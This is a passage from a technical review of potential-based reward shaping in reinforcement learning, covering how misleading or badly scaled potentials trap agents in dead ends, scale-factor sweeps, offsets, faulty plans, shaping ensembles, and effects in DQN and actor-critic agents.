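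*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared learned rewards that were always positive, always negative or able to take either sign. Agents with positive rewards failed in every grid task and always ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In the GoToDoor task, where an episode can end in several ways, agents with negative rewards learned to end episodes early, so they had shorter episodes but fewer successes than agents whose rewards could take either sign.

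## Potentials that point the wrong way

An offset changes the potential of every non-terminal state by the same amount, so it keeps those states in the same order, whereas a potential that points the wrong way ranks some worse states above better ones. If the potential is higher in a dead end than on the way out, the agent gets a reward for entering and a penalty for leaving. Leaving is still part of the best policy, because policy invariance holds for false potentials too, but the agent discovers this only after it has lowered its value estimates far enough.

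### How long one dead end can hold an agent

Suppose a square has walls on three sides. Three of the four actions run into a wall and leave the agent in place, and the fourth moves it to the square outside. The walled square's potential is D higher than that of the square outside, γ is 1, each step gives a reward of −1 before shaping, and all Q-values start at 0. The counts that follow are approximations from the update rule, not published measurements.

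With D = 5, leaving earns −1 − 5 = −6. A bump earns only −1, because standing still brings no shaping reward when γ is 1. If the agent bumps into a wall using the action with the highest Q-value, Q-learning changes that value by

α[−1 + max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] = −α

since the last two terms in the bracket cancel. At α = 0.1, each bump takes 0.1 off the value of one action. Meanwhile the value of leaving heads towards roughly −τD, where τ is the scale factor. All three wall actions have to fall about as far before the agent reliably prefers to leave, and each needs about τD/α bumps to get there. The total is on the order of

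3τD/α

or 150 bumps for D = 5, α = 0.1 and τ = 1. With α = 0.01 it is 1,500. The count also grows in proportion to τ, which is one reason why scale matters in a task like Grześ's S-maze, where straight-line distance leads into dead ends.

The agent leaves several times before the 150 bumps are over. Its first try of the exit lowers that action's value only to −0.6, and six bumps lower a wall action's value to the same level. But walking back in earns 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent returns and keeps bumping into walls.

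Without a cost per step, the agent stays in the dead end much longer. Suppose the learning rate and the difference in potential are the same as before, but the task has a goal reward, γ is 0.99, and the potentials of the dead end and the exit are 10 and 5. By Wiewiora's theorem, the agent learns as if its estimates in the dead end had started at 10, and each bump into a wall multiplies the estimate for that action by 0.999. An estimate needs 693 bumps to fall to 5, so the three wall actions together need about 2,100.

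Random moves often get an agent out of a trap one square deep. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, it takes the exit by chance about once in 40 steps. If the trap is several squares deep and the estimates in each square favour going back in, the agent needs several such moves in a row. The chance that its next moves all lead outward is 1 in 1,600 for two moves, 1 in 64,000 for three, and about 1 in 100 million for five.

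A deeper trap also contains more error to correct. If the potential rises by 1 with each square of a blind alley, the potentials of the squares exceed that of the entrance by 1, 2, 3 and so on. These add up to 55 in an alley of ten squares and 210 in one of twenty, so doubling the depth nearly quadruples the total.

### Hints that stay and hints that fade

A false potential loses its influence as the agent learns, but a false reward that the agent receives on every visit does not. Matignon and colleagues showed this in their 20-by-20 maze by replacing the task's reward with −d², where d is the number of squares to the goal, ignoring walls. This reward is not potential-based. In the first trials the agent could still get out of dead ends, because starting values of 0 were very optimistic under this reward. After a few trials the estimates reflected the distances, so turning back meant choosing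 a lower-valued action. The agent then turned back only when it made several exploratory moves in a row. Matignon and colleagues call this decline in performance an "unlearning phenomenon".

With γ = 0.9, the shortest route need not be the best policy under this reward, although they describe it that way. An agent that waits forever two squares from the goal receives a penalty of 4 per step, or 40 in total after discounting. A detour that spends ten steps six squares away adds a discounted penalty of about 234. Staying in the dead end is then the better policy, and further training only reinforces it.

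Matignon and colleagues delayed the problem with a gentler, bell-shaped reward that peaked at 10 at the goal. They used starting values of 100 and averaged 20 runs. When the bell reached about ten squares from the goal, it covered a few dead ends, and performance began to decline after about 80 trials. Performance did not decline when the bell reached only six squares, and the agent learned faster. A designer would have to know where the dead ends are to choose the narrower bell in advance.

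They recommended starting values with the same bell shape as the reward that had caused the decline. The bell was almost four times as wide, so it covered many more dead ends, yet the agent didn't get trapped. Its tiny peak may account for part of the difference. The rest comes from the update rule, which overwrites a starting value but adds a reward again on every visit. The agent overwrites a fixed potential in the same way, so a false one can cause thousands of collisions, but not an unlimited number.

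Even correct advice can fail when it is given as a permanent reward. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) placed an agent in the top left corner of an open 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right, and gave it a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, its performance got worse over time. As with the one-sided bonus in the corridor, the agent could collect more by moving back and forth forever (about 50 in discounted bonuses) than by walking to the goal (about 32).

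### Faulty plans in a maze of flags

In practice, hints are seldom wrong everywhere. Grześ tested partly wrong ones in a maze of 13 by 18 squares, with five rooms, two halls and six flags. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal square, even if it has missed some flags, and the agent receives a reward of 100 for each flag it holds. Given a list of doors and the room that holds each flag, a planning program produced a 17-step plan of moves and pick-ups that collects all six. The potential rose by about 33 with each step the agent completed.

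Grześ also had to choose a potential for states outside the plan. Setting it to zero would create a trap, because the potential is 300 after nine steps, and if the next door in the plan doesn't exist, every other way out brings a penalty of 300. He therefore let the agent keep the potential of the last plan step it had reached, so that straying from the plan brought no extra penalty.

For comparison, he used three other potentials. One was proportional to the number of flags held, and another combined that count with the plan. The third came from a simplified model of the rooms and flags, which he solved in advance to get a value for every situation. With this "room model", any departure from the best route lowered the potential.

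The agents used SARSA with α = 0.1, with ten runs per condition. In one setting, Q-values started at 0, steps cost nothing, γ was 0.99 and training lasted 10,000 episodes. Grześ calls this start pessimistic because 0 is below the true values, although 0 is also the break-even value. In the other, optimistic setting, Q-values started at 600, each step cost 1, γ was 1 and training lasted 100,000 episodes.

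With a correct plan and values that started at 0, only the agents whose potential included the plan learned to collect all the flags, and they did not do so in every run. Unshaped agents never learned to bring more than one flag. Although the room model was correct everywhere, it did notably worse than the plan. Its potential rose along many different paths, so the agent spread its experience among them. In one run it entered 202 combinations of room and flags during early training, compared with 106 for the agent with the plan. The agent then settled on short routes with few flags because their rewards took less time to spread back to the start.

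Grześ then introduced four faults. The table shows how agents with the plan-based potential coped.

| Fault in the plan | Start at 0 | Start at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| A real door is missing | Agents used the door and beat the faulty plan | Among the fastest, with the best final results |
| It includes a door that doesn't exist | All six flags, seven times out of ten | Less robust, with no guidance once the plan broke down |
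| One flag is missing | No agent overcame the fault | Agents learned to collect the flag, but slowly |
| The flags are in a poor order | Agents had trouble even following the plan | Agents settled for a result below the best |

The missing door did little harm because the potential rewarded its discovery. An agent that walked through it jumped from the sixth step of the plan to the ninth and immediately earned about 100. A missing flag brings no such reward. If value estimates start at 0, an agent that has learned a good route with five flags has little reason to try a detour. If they start at 600, the detour looks attractive until the agent tests it.

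The agent therefore recovered better from the missing flag with optimistic starting values, and coped better with the imaginary door when the values started at 0. It did not overcome the poor order in either setting. Since the two settings also differ in discount factor, step reward and length of training, the starting values may not explain the whole difference. Grześ presents the results as learning curves, which show the ranking of the methods more clearly than how many episodes each fault delayed learning.

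Penalties for leaving the plan made some faults worse. When one flag was missing from the plan, the agent with the room model never got beyond the best five-flag route, even from a start of 600. The agent with the plan could wander and eventually found the sixth flag, though an agent using a simple count of flags found it sooner. Unshaped agents were extremely slow from the same start but finished with the best results. The agent with the room model did recover from the imaginary door. Its episodes were long and unstable at first but steadily improved, because the model still had a value for every situation after the plan had failed.

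Adding the flag count to the plan was an easy safeguard that guided the agent where the plan failed at the imaginary door. From a start of 0, it was the only method that did significantly better than the others with the poor order, but the agent still only came close to the best result the faulty plan allowed.

### When a wrong plan is better than none

Müller and colleagues also trained unshaped agents on their planning tasks, which provides a baseline for each faulty plan. Q-learning without a plan reliably solved the household task in 40% of runs by the end of training. Agents with a linear potential never succeeded when given the plan with the ten useless subgoals, so for them that plan was worse than having no plan.

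The crafting task had the opposite result. The agent had to make a series of tools, and stepping into a lake of lava ended the episode. The plan was impossible to follow because its first step was to gather four pieces of wood, and the agent could carry only one of each item. Without a plan, no agent reached the goal in any test. The agents with an exponential potential succeeded by skipping the plan's early steps.

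In a small platform game, the plan used for shaping included climbing down a ladder that breaks after one use, which would strand the agent on the lower level. The plan also left out a hidden key. Shaped agents still did slightly better than unshaped ones, which could already solve the game.

The share of wrong steps doesn't explain these results. The useless subgoals in the household task harmed learning mostly by raising the potential before the agent reached the useful part of the plan. The crafting plan contained steps that no agent could carry out in order, but reaching a later step still raised the potential.

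The training method also reduced the risk of the agent getting stuck. The exploration rate ε started at 1 and shrank by 5% each time the agent reached the goal. The agent therefore moved at random until its first success, so a misleading potential could not confine it to a dead end, as it could with an agent that starts with ε = 0.1.

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* handles approximate plans differently in simulated robot manipulation. It gives up strict policy invariance and guarantees only that the agent's long-term behaviour stays the same. This allows shaping rewards that the potential-based form rules out.

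### Advice that always prefers the worse route

A reversed potential points away from the goal everywhere, so the whole task becomes one blind alley, with the start at the closed end and the goal at the entrance. If the potential falls by 1 with each step towards the goal, the total excess along a 20-step route is 210, the same as in the alley of 20 squares.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) tested reversed advice on a grid of four squares. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and an "expert" gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. The paper's main target was the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which turns any advice, given as rewards for actions, into a potential.

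The conversion is less simple than it looks. A designer who wants to encourage one action might give that action a potential of 1 and all others 0. At γ = 1, taking the action and then any other earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent learns to avoid it. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead let the agent learn a potential Φ(s, a) for each action, in the same way as it learns Q-values, but from the negative of the advice h. Once Φ has settled, on average

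Φ(s, a) = −h(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and therefore

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = h(s, a)

The left side of the second equation is a shaping reward equal to the advice. On the 20-by-20 grid, the same advice had misled an agent as a permanent reward. An agent given this shaping reward there learned significantly faster than one without advice.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the method preserves the optimal policy if Φ starts at zero, because the shaping rewards summed from the beginning of training leave only −Φ₀(s, a), which is zero. Behboudian and colleagues point out that this is correct only for the agent's first action. When the agent meets a state at a later time t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero. Because this term differs between actions, it can change which one ranks highest. A potential that depended only on the state would shift every action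 in that state equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

In the four-square grid, with a discount factor of 0.3, an agent that shuttles between the start and a square next to the goal collects a reward of 1 on every second step. Its discounted return from that square is about 1.10, more than the 1 it would earn by entering the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the earlier method did not converge to the optimal policy, and raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 didn't help.

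Behboudian and colleagues first corrected the method by adding the current potential back during action selection, so that the agent chooses the action that maximises Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a). The agents then recovered from the bad advice, but with good advice they learned more slowly than agents that received none. Good advice makes the potential increasingly negative during training. The amount the agent adds back is therefore more negative than the potentials that shaped its earlier rewards, which penalises the actions the expert recommended.

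Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task's own reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the advice has no effect on the choice of action. The designer therefore decides how long bad advice can do harm by choosing C, whereas the harm from a false potential lasts until the agent has overwritten it.

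Agents with this method found the optimal policy under both good and bad advice on the four-square grid. They also learned faster than unshaped agents on a larger grid and on cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Behboudian and colleagues tested only good advice on those two tasks. On the small grid, they chose the best of four values of C for each kind of advice, which was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good. With C = 5, the advice was gone by the sixth episode. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot choose C this way, so the experiment shows that agents can recover from reversed advice but gives little idea of how much learning suffers when C is too large.

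### Learning how far to trust a hint

Agents can also learn from experience how much weight to give a hint. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiplied the shaping reward f by a learned weight z for each state and action:

r + z(s, a) f(s, a)

During training, the agent alternates between improving its policy on the weighted reward and adjusting the weights to raise the return that this policy earns from the task's own reward. If a large weight pushed the policy towards actions that earned little of that reward, the weight falls.

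It is hard to calculate how a change in the weights would alter the policy, so Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first feeds the weights to the policy as an extra input, so that the policy responds to them directly. The second traces the weights' effect through only the latest policy update, and the third also keeps a running record of their effect through all earlier updates.

Tests of the methods on cart-pole and simulated robots included one with a harmful shaping reward. The agents learned good policies despite it, and in some tests they turned harmful rewards into helpful ones. If the reward is simply reversed, a negative weight is enough to correct it. Advice that is wrong at every choice is as informative as advice that is always right, so an agent that can learn the sign may gain more from it than from advice that is wrong at random.

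The weights can improve only if the task's own reward differs between better and worse behaviour. In cart-pole it differs early, since the agent receives −1 whenever the pole falls. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, an agent stuck in a dead end earns 0 whatever the weights are, so it has no evidence that the hint is bad. The weighted reward also no longer has the potential-based form, so the proof of policy invariance doesn't apply.

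A designer who distrusts every available hint can have the agent learn its own potential. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, divided the state space into large blocks and had the agent learn a value for each block alongside Q-values for the finer states within it. The block values served as the potential and started at 0, so the agent began with no false preferences. Because the agent learned these values from the task's rewards, further experience could correct them. But such a potential gives no guidance until the agent receives its first reward. It can also mislead the agent if a block contains squares on both sides of a wall, because all of them get the same value even when one side is a dead end.

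## Multiplying a potential

The scale factor τ is one positive number for all states, unlike Hu and colleagues' learned weights. τΦ is therefore still a potential, and policy invariance holds at any scale. Scaling up strengthens good guidance, but it also makes every trap in the potential harder to escape.

### The sign that scale can change

Scaling by τ cannot change the sign of F, but it can change the sign of the total reward the agent learns from, r + τF. If Q-values start at 0, the sign of that total determines whether a move that has been tried once looks better or worse than the untried actions.

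Suppose γ is 1, each step gives −1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The totals are:

| Scale factor τ | Step towards the goal | Standing still | Step away from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 100 | 99 | −1 | −101 |

When τ is below 1, even a correct step has a lower estimate than the untried actions after the update, so the agent tries those next. At τ = 1, the correct step and the untried actions have equal estimates. When τ is above 1, the estimate of a correct step rises immediately, and a greedy agent repeats it.

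The last column is also the penalty for leaving a dead end, since the way out leads away from the goal. The dead end in the previous section held the agent for about 150 bumps at τ = 1. It would hold the agent for about 300 at τ = 2 and about 15,000 at τ = 100.

With discounting, a larger τ helps only where the shaping reward F is already positive. On a chain with a positive distance potential and γ = 0.95, a forward step from position n has F = 0.95 − 0.05n. With a step reward of −1, the total reward is negative everywhere at τ = 1. It is positive for the first nine steps at τ = 2 and for the first thirteen at τ = 3, but no scale makes it positive from position 19 onwards. This fits Grześ's results on a chain of 16 states, where the improvement was already significant at τ = 2.

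Once τ is very large, increasing it further changes little. The task's reward of −1 is then negligible next to τF, and multiplying all rewards by the same number also multiplies all Q-values by that number if they started at 0. This preserves their ranking, so an epsilon-greedy agent makes the same choices. An agent with τ = 10,000 therefore behaves much like one with τ = 100 for a long time.

### A sweep from 0.1 to 10,000

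Grześ varied τ over this range with γ = 1 and a step reward, using the same SARSA learner and three tasks as in his comparison of positive and negative potentials. On the random walk, here with 64 states, values of τ below 1 gave worse results than τ = 1, and values above 1 gave better results until performance levelled off. Even τ = 10,000 did no harm. When the potential orders nearly every pair of states correctly, an agent that follows it almost exclusively still moves in the right direction.

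In Maze, where the potential ignores the walls, τ = 2 gave the best results and every higher value tested did worse. In S-maze, where the potential leads the agent into dead ends, the first episodes were very long at τ = 50 and τ = 100. At τ = 10,000, the agent did not reach the goal in a reasonable time.

These results match the dead-end arithmetic, since S-maze requires several steps in a row against the potential's advice.

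### Why a perfect potential can gain from scaling up

Suppose the potential equals the true optimal value of every state, with γ = 1, a step reward and Q-values that start at 0. The agent then gets a total reward of exactly 0 for a correct step, so it can't tell that step from an untried action, as happens on Müller and Kudenko's grid. Grześ explains that even with a perfect potential, the agent has to learn what its actions do. The potential ranks the states, but the agent doesn't know in advance which action leads to the better one.

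With τ = 2, the same step has a total reward of +1. At α = 0.1, its estimate rises to 0.1 on the first try, and the greedy agent repeats it without testing the alternatives. Viewed as a starting value, the scaled potential puts a state ten steps from the goal at −20, although its true value is −10. Because the estimates are too low everywhere, the estimate of an action that proves better than expected rises above the others. The agent therefore explores less, but it may settle too early if the potential is wrong.

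This gain depends on the step reward. Under a goal reward with γ below 1, a perfect potential gives a shaping reward of 0 for every correct step before the goal, so multiplying the potential by τ changes the reward for only one correct step, the one into the goal. The state before the goal has a true value of 1, so with the terminal potential at zero, that step earns 1 − τ. If γ is 0.95 and τ is 2, entering the goal from that state earns −1, stepping back earns about −0.2, and bumping into a wall earns −0.1. After trying each action once, the agent gives entering the goal the lowest estimated value.

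### Two as a default setting

Grześ suggested τ = 2 for practical use because it gave the best results in all three tasks. He tested no values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 10, so the best τ on Maze could lie anywhere from 1 to 10. All three potentials also contained useful information. He notes that if a potential were completely misleading, any amount of shaping would slow learning.

A scale factor also depends on the units of the potential. Klassen describes grid experiments by Ng and colleagues in which a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The agent could expect to gain about 0.8 squares per step, so Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance in squares by 0.8, which is a scale factor of 1.25.

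The same reasoning suggests that some of the benefit in the sweep came from correcting the units. On the random walk, a move goes the wrong way 20% of the time, so the agent gains 0.6 positions per step on average. Advancing one position therefore takes about 1.67 steps, and τ = 2 is only 1.2 times the factor that matches the true values. In the open parts of Maze, the matching factor is about 1.25 to 1.77, depending on the direction of the goal, and walls raise it. S-maze fits this explanation less well, because diagonal moves lower the factor to between 0.9 and 1.3 in open space.

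In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of potential, the agent's own current estimate of each state's value, and multiplied it by a factor η. They tried seven values of η from 0 to 10 on 40 Atari video games. Here too, the combined score was best near η = 2 and fell at higher values.

However, if learning settles, η = 2 gives a potential two thirds of the true value, not twice it. Shaping subtracts the potential from the values that the agent learns, so the agent's estimates shrink as η grows, and the potential ends up at η/(1 + η) of the true value. In a small grid with a table of values, Adamczyk and colleagues found the fastest learning at an η of roughly 0.3, which gives about a quarter of the true value. A potential that moves with the agent's estimates also differs from a fixed one, so the agreement on the number 2 is probably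 a coincidence.

For a fixed potential, τ = 2 is a reasonable first guess if the potential is measured in steps, each step gives a reward of −1, and the guide is broadly right. The designer needs a different value of τ if the potential is on another scale.

### Many scales, one stream of data

Testing several values of τ requires extra training runs, which can take more time than shaping saves. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, which is separate from the advice method in the previous section, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to avoid this tuning. Their agent chose every action uniformly at random. A set of learners, each with its own potential and scale factor, learned from this single stream of experience.

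One task was mountain car, with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a limit of 2,000 steps per episode. Of the three potentials, one favoured positions further to the right, another greater height and the third greater speed. Each ranged from 0 to 1 before scaling. Every five episodes, the researchers paused learning and ran each learner's greedy policy once. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes each.

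For the height potential, they compared scale factors of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 and reported that small differences had a "dramatic effect" on performance. These factors are much larger than τ = 2 because of the units. A trip of 150 steps at −1 each has a discounted return of about −78, so a potential between 0 and 1 has to be multiplied by a factor of tens to be comparable in size with the values it is supposed to approximate.

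This test differs from the sweep on the mazes because the agent behaved randomly. The potential had no influence on what the agent did, so no scale could guide its exploration or trap it. Scale changed only the value estimates and, through them, the greedy policy that the researchers tested. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the benefit of shaping in this setting to information spreading faster through the updates. In Grześ's experiments, the estimates also determined where the agent went next, so a bad scale could degrade the data it collected.

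A well-chosen scale doesn't fix a misleading potential either. In mountain car, the agent must move away from the goal to build momentum, and the position potential discourages this. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues on the same task, reports results for this potential with a tuned scale. It reduced the average trip from 785 steps to 379 over the first 20 episodes, but over the last 20, trips averaged 290 steps with it and 185 without shaping.

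### Letting the scales vote

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by having the learners vote on which action to take. Each learner ranks the available actions, giving 0 points to the worst, 1 to the next and so on, and the action with the most points wins. They use rankings rather than an average of the learners' estimates because the estimates of a learner with τ = 10,000 can be thousands of times larger than the others' and would dominate the average.

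The mountain car experiments compared two ensembles of 16 learners with an ensemble of three learners whose scales were tuned. Each larger ensemble had one learner without shaping and 15 that used the three potentials at five scales each. One used scales from 20 to 100. The other used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, a range that requires no knowledge of the right size. Neither performed significantly differently from the tuned ensemble, although many of their members did much worse on their own.

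The second task was cart-pole, with one potential for the pole's angle and one for its angular speed. The ensemble had 11 learners, used the wide range of scales, and was tested in 100 runs of 1,000 episodes. With the angle potential, voting across scales did much better than the average member. With the speed potential, it only matched the average, because all its members performed similarly. The full ensemble did as well as the better of the two. This task had no tuned ensemble for comparison, so the evidence that voting can replace tuning comes only from mountain car.

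Voting needs no extra interaction with the task, but computation and memory grow with the number of learners. According to Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Scale Reward Shaping via an Off-Policy Ensemble*, the work for each learner grows in proportion to the number of active features. They point out that the underlying system, Horde, has learned thousands of policies in real time. Sixteen learners need little computation and memory on a small task, but would need much more if each were a large neural network.

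The more serious limitation is that the learners train on data from random behaviour. Horde's convergence guarantee requires the agent's behaviour to stay fixed or change slowly, so the agent can't use the ensemble to choose actions while it learns. If random moves almost never reach the goal, the data contains almost no task reward, and shaping can't help the agent find it.

Weak members can also slightly reduce an ensemble's performance. In the earlier mountain car experiment, the learner using only the speed potential took 150 steps per episode over the last 20 episodes, while an ensemble that also included the other two potentials and an unshaped learner averaged 162. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect a vote among all members to work less well when only a few scales of a few potentials are useful, and suggest selecting which learners to include.

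### A limit from the last step

Müller and Kudenko approached scale from the end of the episode. The terminal potential is zero, so a step from state s into the goal has a total reward of r_goal − Φ(s). A step into any other ending has r − Φ(s), where r is the ordinary step's reward. They require that the first try should make reaching the goal look better and any other ending look worse:

r_goal − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init

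r − Φ(s) < (1 − γ)Q_init

Rearranging gives an upper and a lower limit on the potential:

r − (1 − γ)Q_init < Φ(s) < r_goal − (1 − γ)Q_init

The two limits differ by r_goal − r. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the potential must fit within a range of width 1. If the Q-values start at 0, that range runs from 0 to 1.

The factor (1 − γ) comes from the paper's condition for ordinary steps, where the next state also starts at Q_init. If the agent keeps the value of terminal states at zero, as the paper requires, the correct comparison is with Q_init itself. The range then runs from r − Q_init to r_goal − Q_init. This shifts the range unless Q_init is 0, but its width is still one. The estimate next to the goal must therefore start below 1, the true value of the last step. Where an episode can fail, the estimate must start above 0.

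From this limit, Müller and Kudenko conclude that scaling the potential can't make up for a mismatch between the starting Q-values and the task's reward. In their 25-by-25 grid with a goal reward, γ = 0.95 and Q-values that start at 1, the shaping reward must exceed 0.05 to raise the estimate of the first correct step. A potential that grows exponentially from 1/32 at the start to 1 at the goal gives only about 0.0007.

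Multiplying the potential by 76 would bring that step's reward above 0.05. But the square next to the goal would then have a potential of about 71, and the reward for the last step would be about −70. The matching offset of −1 corrects the ordinary steps and gives a reward of about 1.07 for the last step.

### Why large scales worked anyway

Under a step reward, r_goal and r are equal, so the permitted range has zero width and no potential can satisfy both conditions everywhere. Yet Grześ improved learning with τ = 2 under this reward, and on the random walk he could raise τ to 10,000 without harm.

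Only the upper limit matters in his tasks, unlike those behind the bound. The lower limit applies only where an episode can stop without reaching the goal, through another ending or a time limit. In the random walk and the two mazes, the goal is the only terminal state, and episodes in some of his experiments ran for millions of steps. With γ = 1 and Q-values that start at 0, the upper limit requires the potential next to the goal to be below −1. A negative distance potential has the value −τ in that state, so it meets this condition whenever τ is greater than 1.

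The positive potential gives the same rewards at γ = 1 if the goal keeps its potential. Keeping it doesn't change the best policy when episodes can end only at a single goal, but with discounting it can. If the goal's potential is set to zero instead, scaling up a positive potential increases the penalty on the last step, as in the example with a perfect potential.

Both sets of conditions also concern only an agent's first updates. They can be used to predict whether trying a move once will make it look better or worse, but not how long an error will last. On S-maze, a negative distance potential with τ = 10,000 would satisfy the upper limit and still lead the agent into the dead end. Conversely, an agent can recover from a first update in the wrong direction if later experience corrects it soon enough. First updates mattered even less for Harutyunyan and colleagues' learners, because random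 behaviour kept supplying data about every action.

The experiments don't contradict the bound, but they don't test it directly, because Grześ swept τ without discounting, and Müller and Kudenko varied the offset instead of the scale. A sweep of τ under a discounted goal reward would show how much time an agent loses when its potential leaves the range of width one.

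## Badly scaled potentials in neural-network agents

Most of the results so far concern agents that store a separate Q-value for every state and action in a table. A task with camera images or joint angles has too many states for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the values. Wiewiora's theorem then no longer describes the agent exactly, and the size of a potential affects learning in new ways.

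### What the network has to fit

Shaping changes the optimal value of each action from Q\*(s, a) to Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), which the network has to learn. If the potential is close to the true values, the network has little left to learn. If the potential is far too large, most of what the network has to learn is the potential with its sign reversed.

A potential that runs from 0 to 100 reduces precision because the network's outputs must cover a range of about 100. An error of 0.1% of that range is five times the 0.02 difference between a good step and a bad one near the goal, under a goal reward with γ = 0.99. In a table, further visits would remove the error from each entry separately, but a network shares its weights between states, so correcting the error in one state can undo a correction in another.

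Large errors also produce large changes to the weights. Many programs therefore use the Huber loss, which adjusts the network as if any error above 1 were 1. With this cap, a single table entry with a fixed target and α = 0.1 takes about 1,010 updates to reduce an error of 100 to 0.1, compared with 66 without it. The cap keeps training stable, but the number of updates needed grows roughly in proportion to the initial error.

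The designer also loses control of the starting values. Müller and Kudenko sampled the outputs of untrained networks for a cart-pole task and found that they usually lay between −1 and 1, depending on the random initial weights. Updates for other states may also change a state's value before the agent first reaches it. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for such networks.

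How much this uncertainty matters depends on the task's reward. The condition for a first update multiplies the starting value by (1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a starting value between −1 and 1 changes the threshold by at most 0.01. That is negligible next to a step reward of −1, but under a goal reward the shaping reward for a single step may itself be 0.01 or less.

### Clipped rewards

Some training programs clip rewards to keep them in a narrow range. If a program clips the sum of the task reward and F, the shaping rewards may no longer cancel. The five-position corridor shows the damage when the potential is twice the position, γ is 0.9 and the program limits every reward to between −1 and 1:

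| Behaviour from position 2 | Discounted shaping total | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Right to 4, then against the wall for ever | −4 | −4.58 |
| Left to 0, then against the wall for ever | −4 | −1.9 |
| Back and forth between 2 and 3 for ever | −4 | 0.53 |

Moving from 2 to 3 gives a reward of 1.4 and moving back gives −2.4, but clipping changes these to 1 and −1. Each round trip from 2 now has a positive discounted return, and a single reward of 1 for reaching position 4 would not make walking right better than pacing between 2 and 3. More training would therefore only reinforce the pacing.

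Reward clipping doesn't affect the shaping reward F if F is added afterwards. In their Atari experiments, Adamczyk and colleagues used the standard set-up, which clips every task reward to −1, 0 or 1, and added F later, when the program computed the learning targets.

### Offsets in two deep Q-networks

Müller and Kudenko tested their offset on DQN, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values and learns from stored past steps. They used a standard implementation with default settings, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten runs per condition. They labelled each condition by b, the constant added to the reward of every non-terminal step. At this discount factor, b corresponds to an offset of −100b in the potential, so a positive b means a strongly negative potential.

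In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, up to a limit of 500 steps. The potential increased as the pole became more upright. When b was zero or negative, shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones and ended with better policies. When b was positive, performance stayed close to zero throughout.

The treatment of terminal states probably explains the failure. With b = 1, the potential lies between −100 and −99, so the step on which the pole falls gives a reward of about 100, while an ordinary step gives about 2. Balancing for the whole episode still gives a higher return, nearly 200 from the start. But the network's estimates begin near zero and have to build up to that figure from many small rewards, while the reward for falling arrives at once.

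In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode stops after 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, an imperfect guide because the car must slow down whenever it changes direction. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1. The best policies came from b = 1, the value the formula gives for a reward of −1. The large reward for ending an episode did no harm because, apart from the step limit, episodes end only when the car reaches the hilltop.

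The same constant was the best choice in one task and ruined performance in the other. However, both tasks have a reward of size 1 on every step, so the uncertain starting values hardly matter. The paper does not test offsets in a network agent with a goal reward, where the matching value would be hardest to find.

### A bad potential as a bad critic

Many modern agents do not choose actions by comparing Q-values. An actor-critic agent has one network, the actor, that gives a probability for each action, and another, the critic, that estimates V(s), the return to expect from a state under the current policy. The agent makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected. The simplest measure of this is the temporal-difference error:

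δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Adding the shaping reward gives

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

The right-hand side is the error that an unshaped agent would compute with V + Φ as its critic. If the critic's outputs start near zero, V + Φ starts close to Φ, so a bad potential acts in effect as a bad initial critic.

How much harm a bad critic does depends on how far the agent relies on it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the estimate that many actor-critic programs now use:

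A = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

A is the estimated advantage, or how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the reward from one step and the critic's estimate of what follows. At λ = 1, it uses the sum of all the rewards that followed, and the critic is only a baseline. Since shaping changes each δ as shown above, it changes the whole sum in the same way. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, states that for PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, shaping leaves each sample's estimated advantage unchanged if the critic is lowered by Φ.

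To see what λ does to a faulty potential, write e(s) for the error in V + Φ at state s. Collecting the errors in the sum gives

−e(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[e(s₁) + γλe(s₂) + (γλ)²e(s₃) + …]

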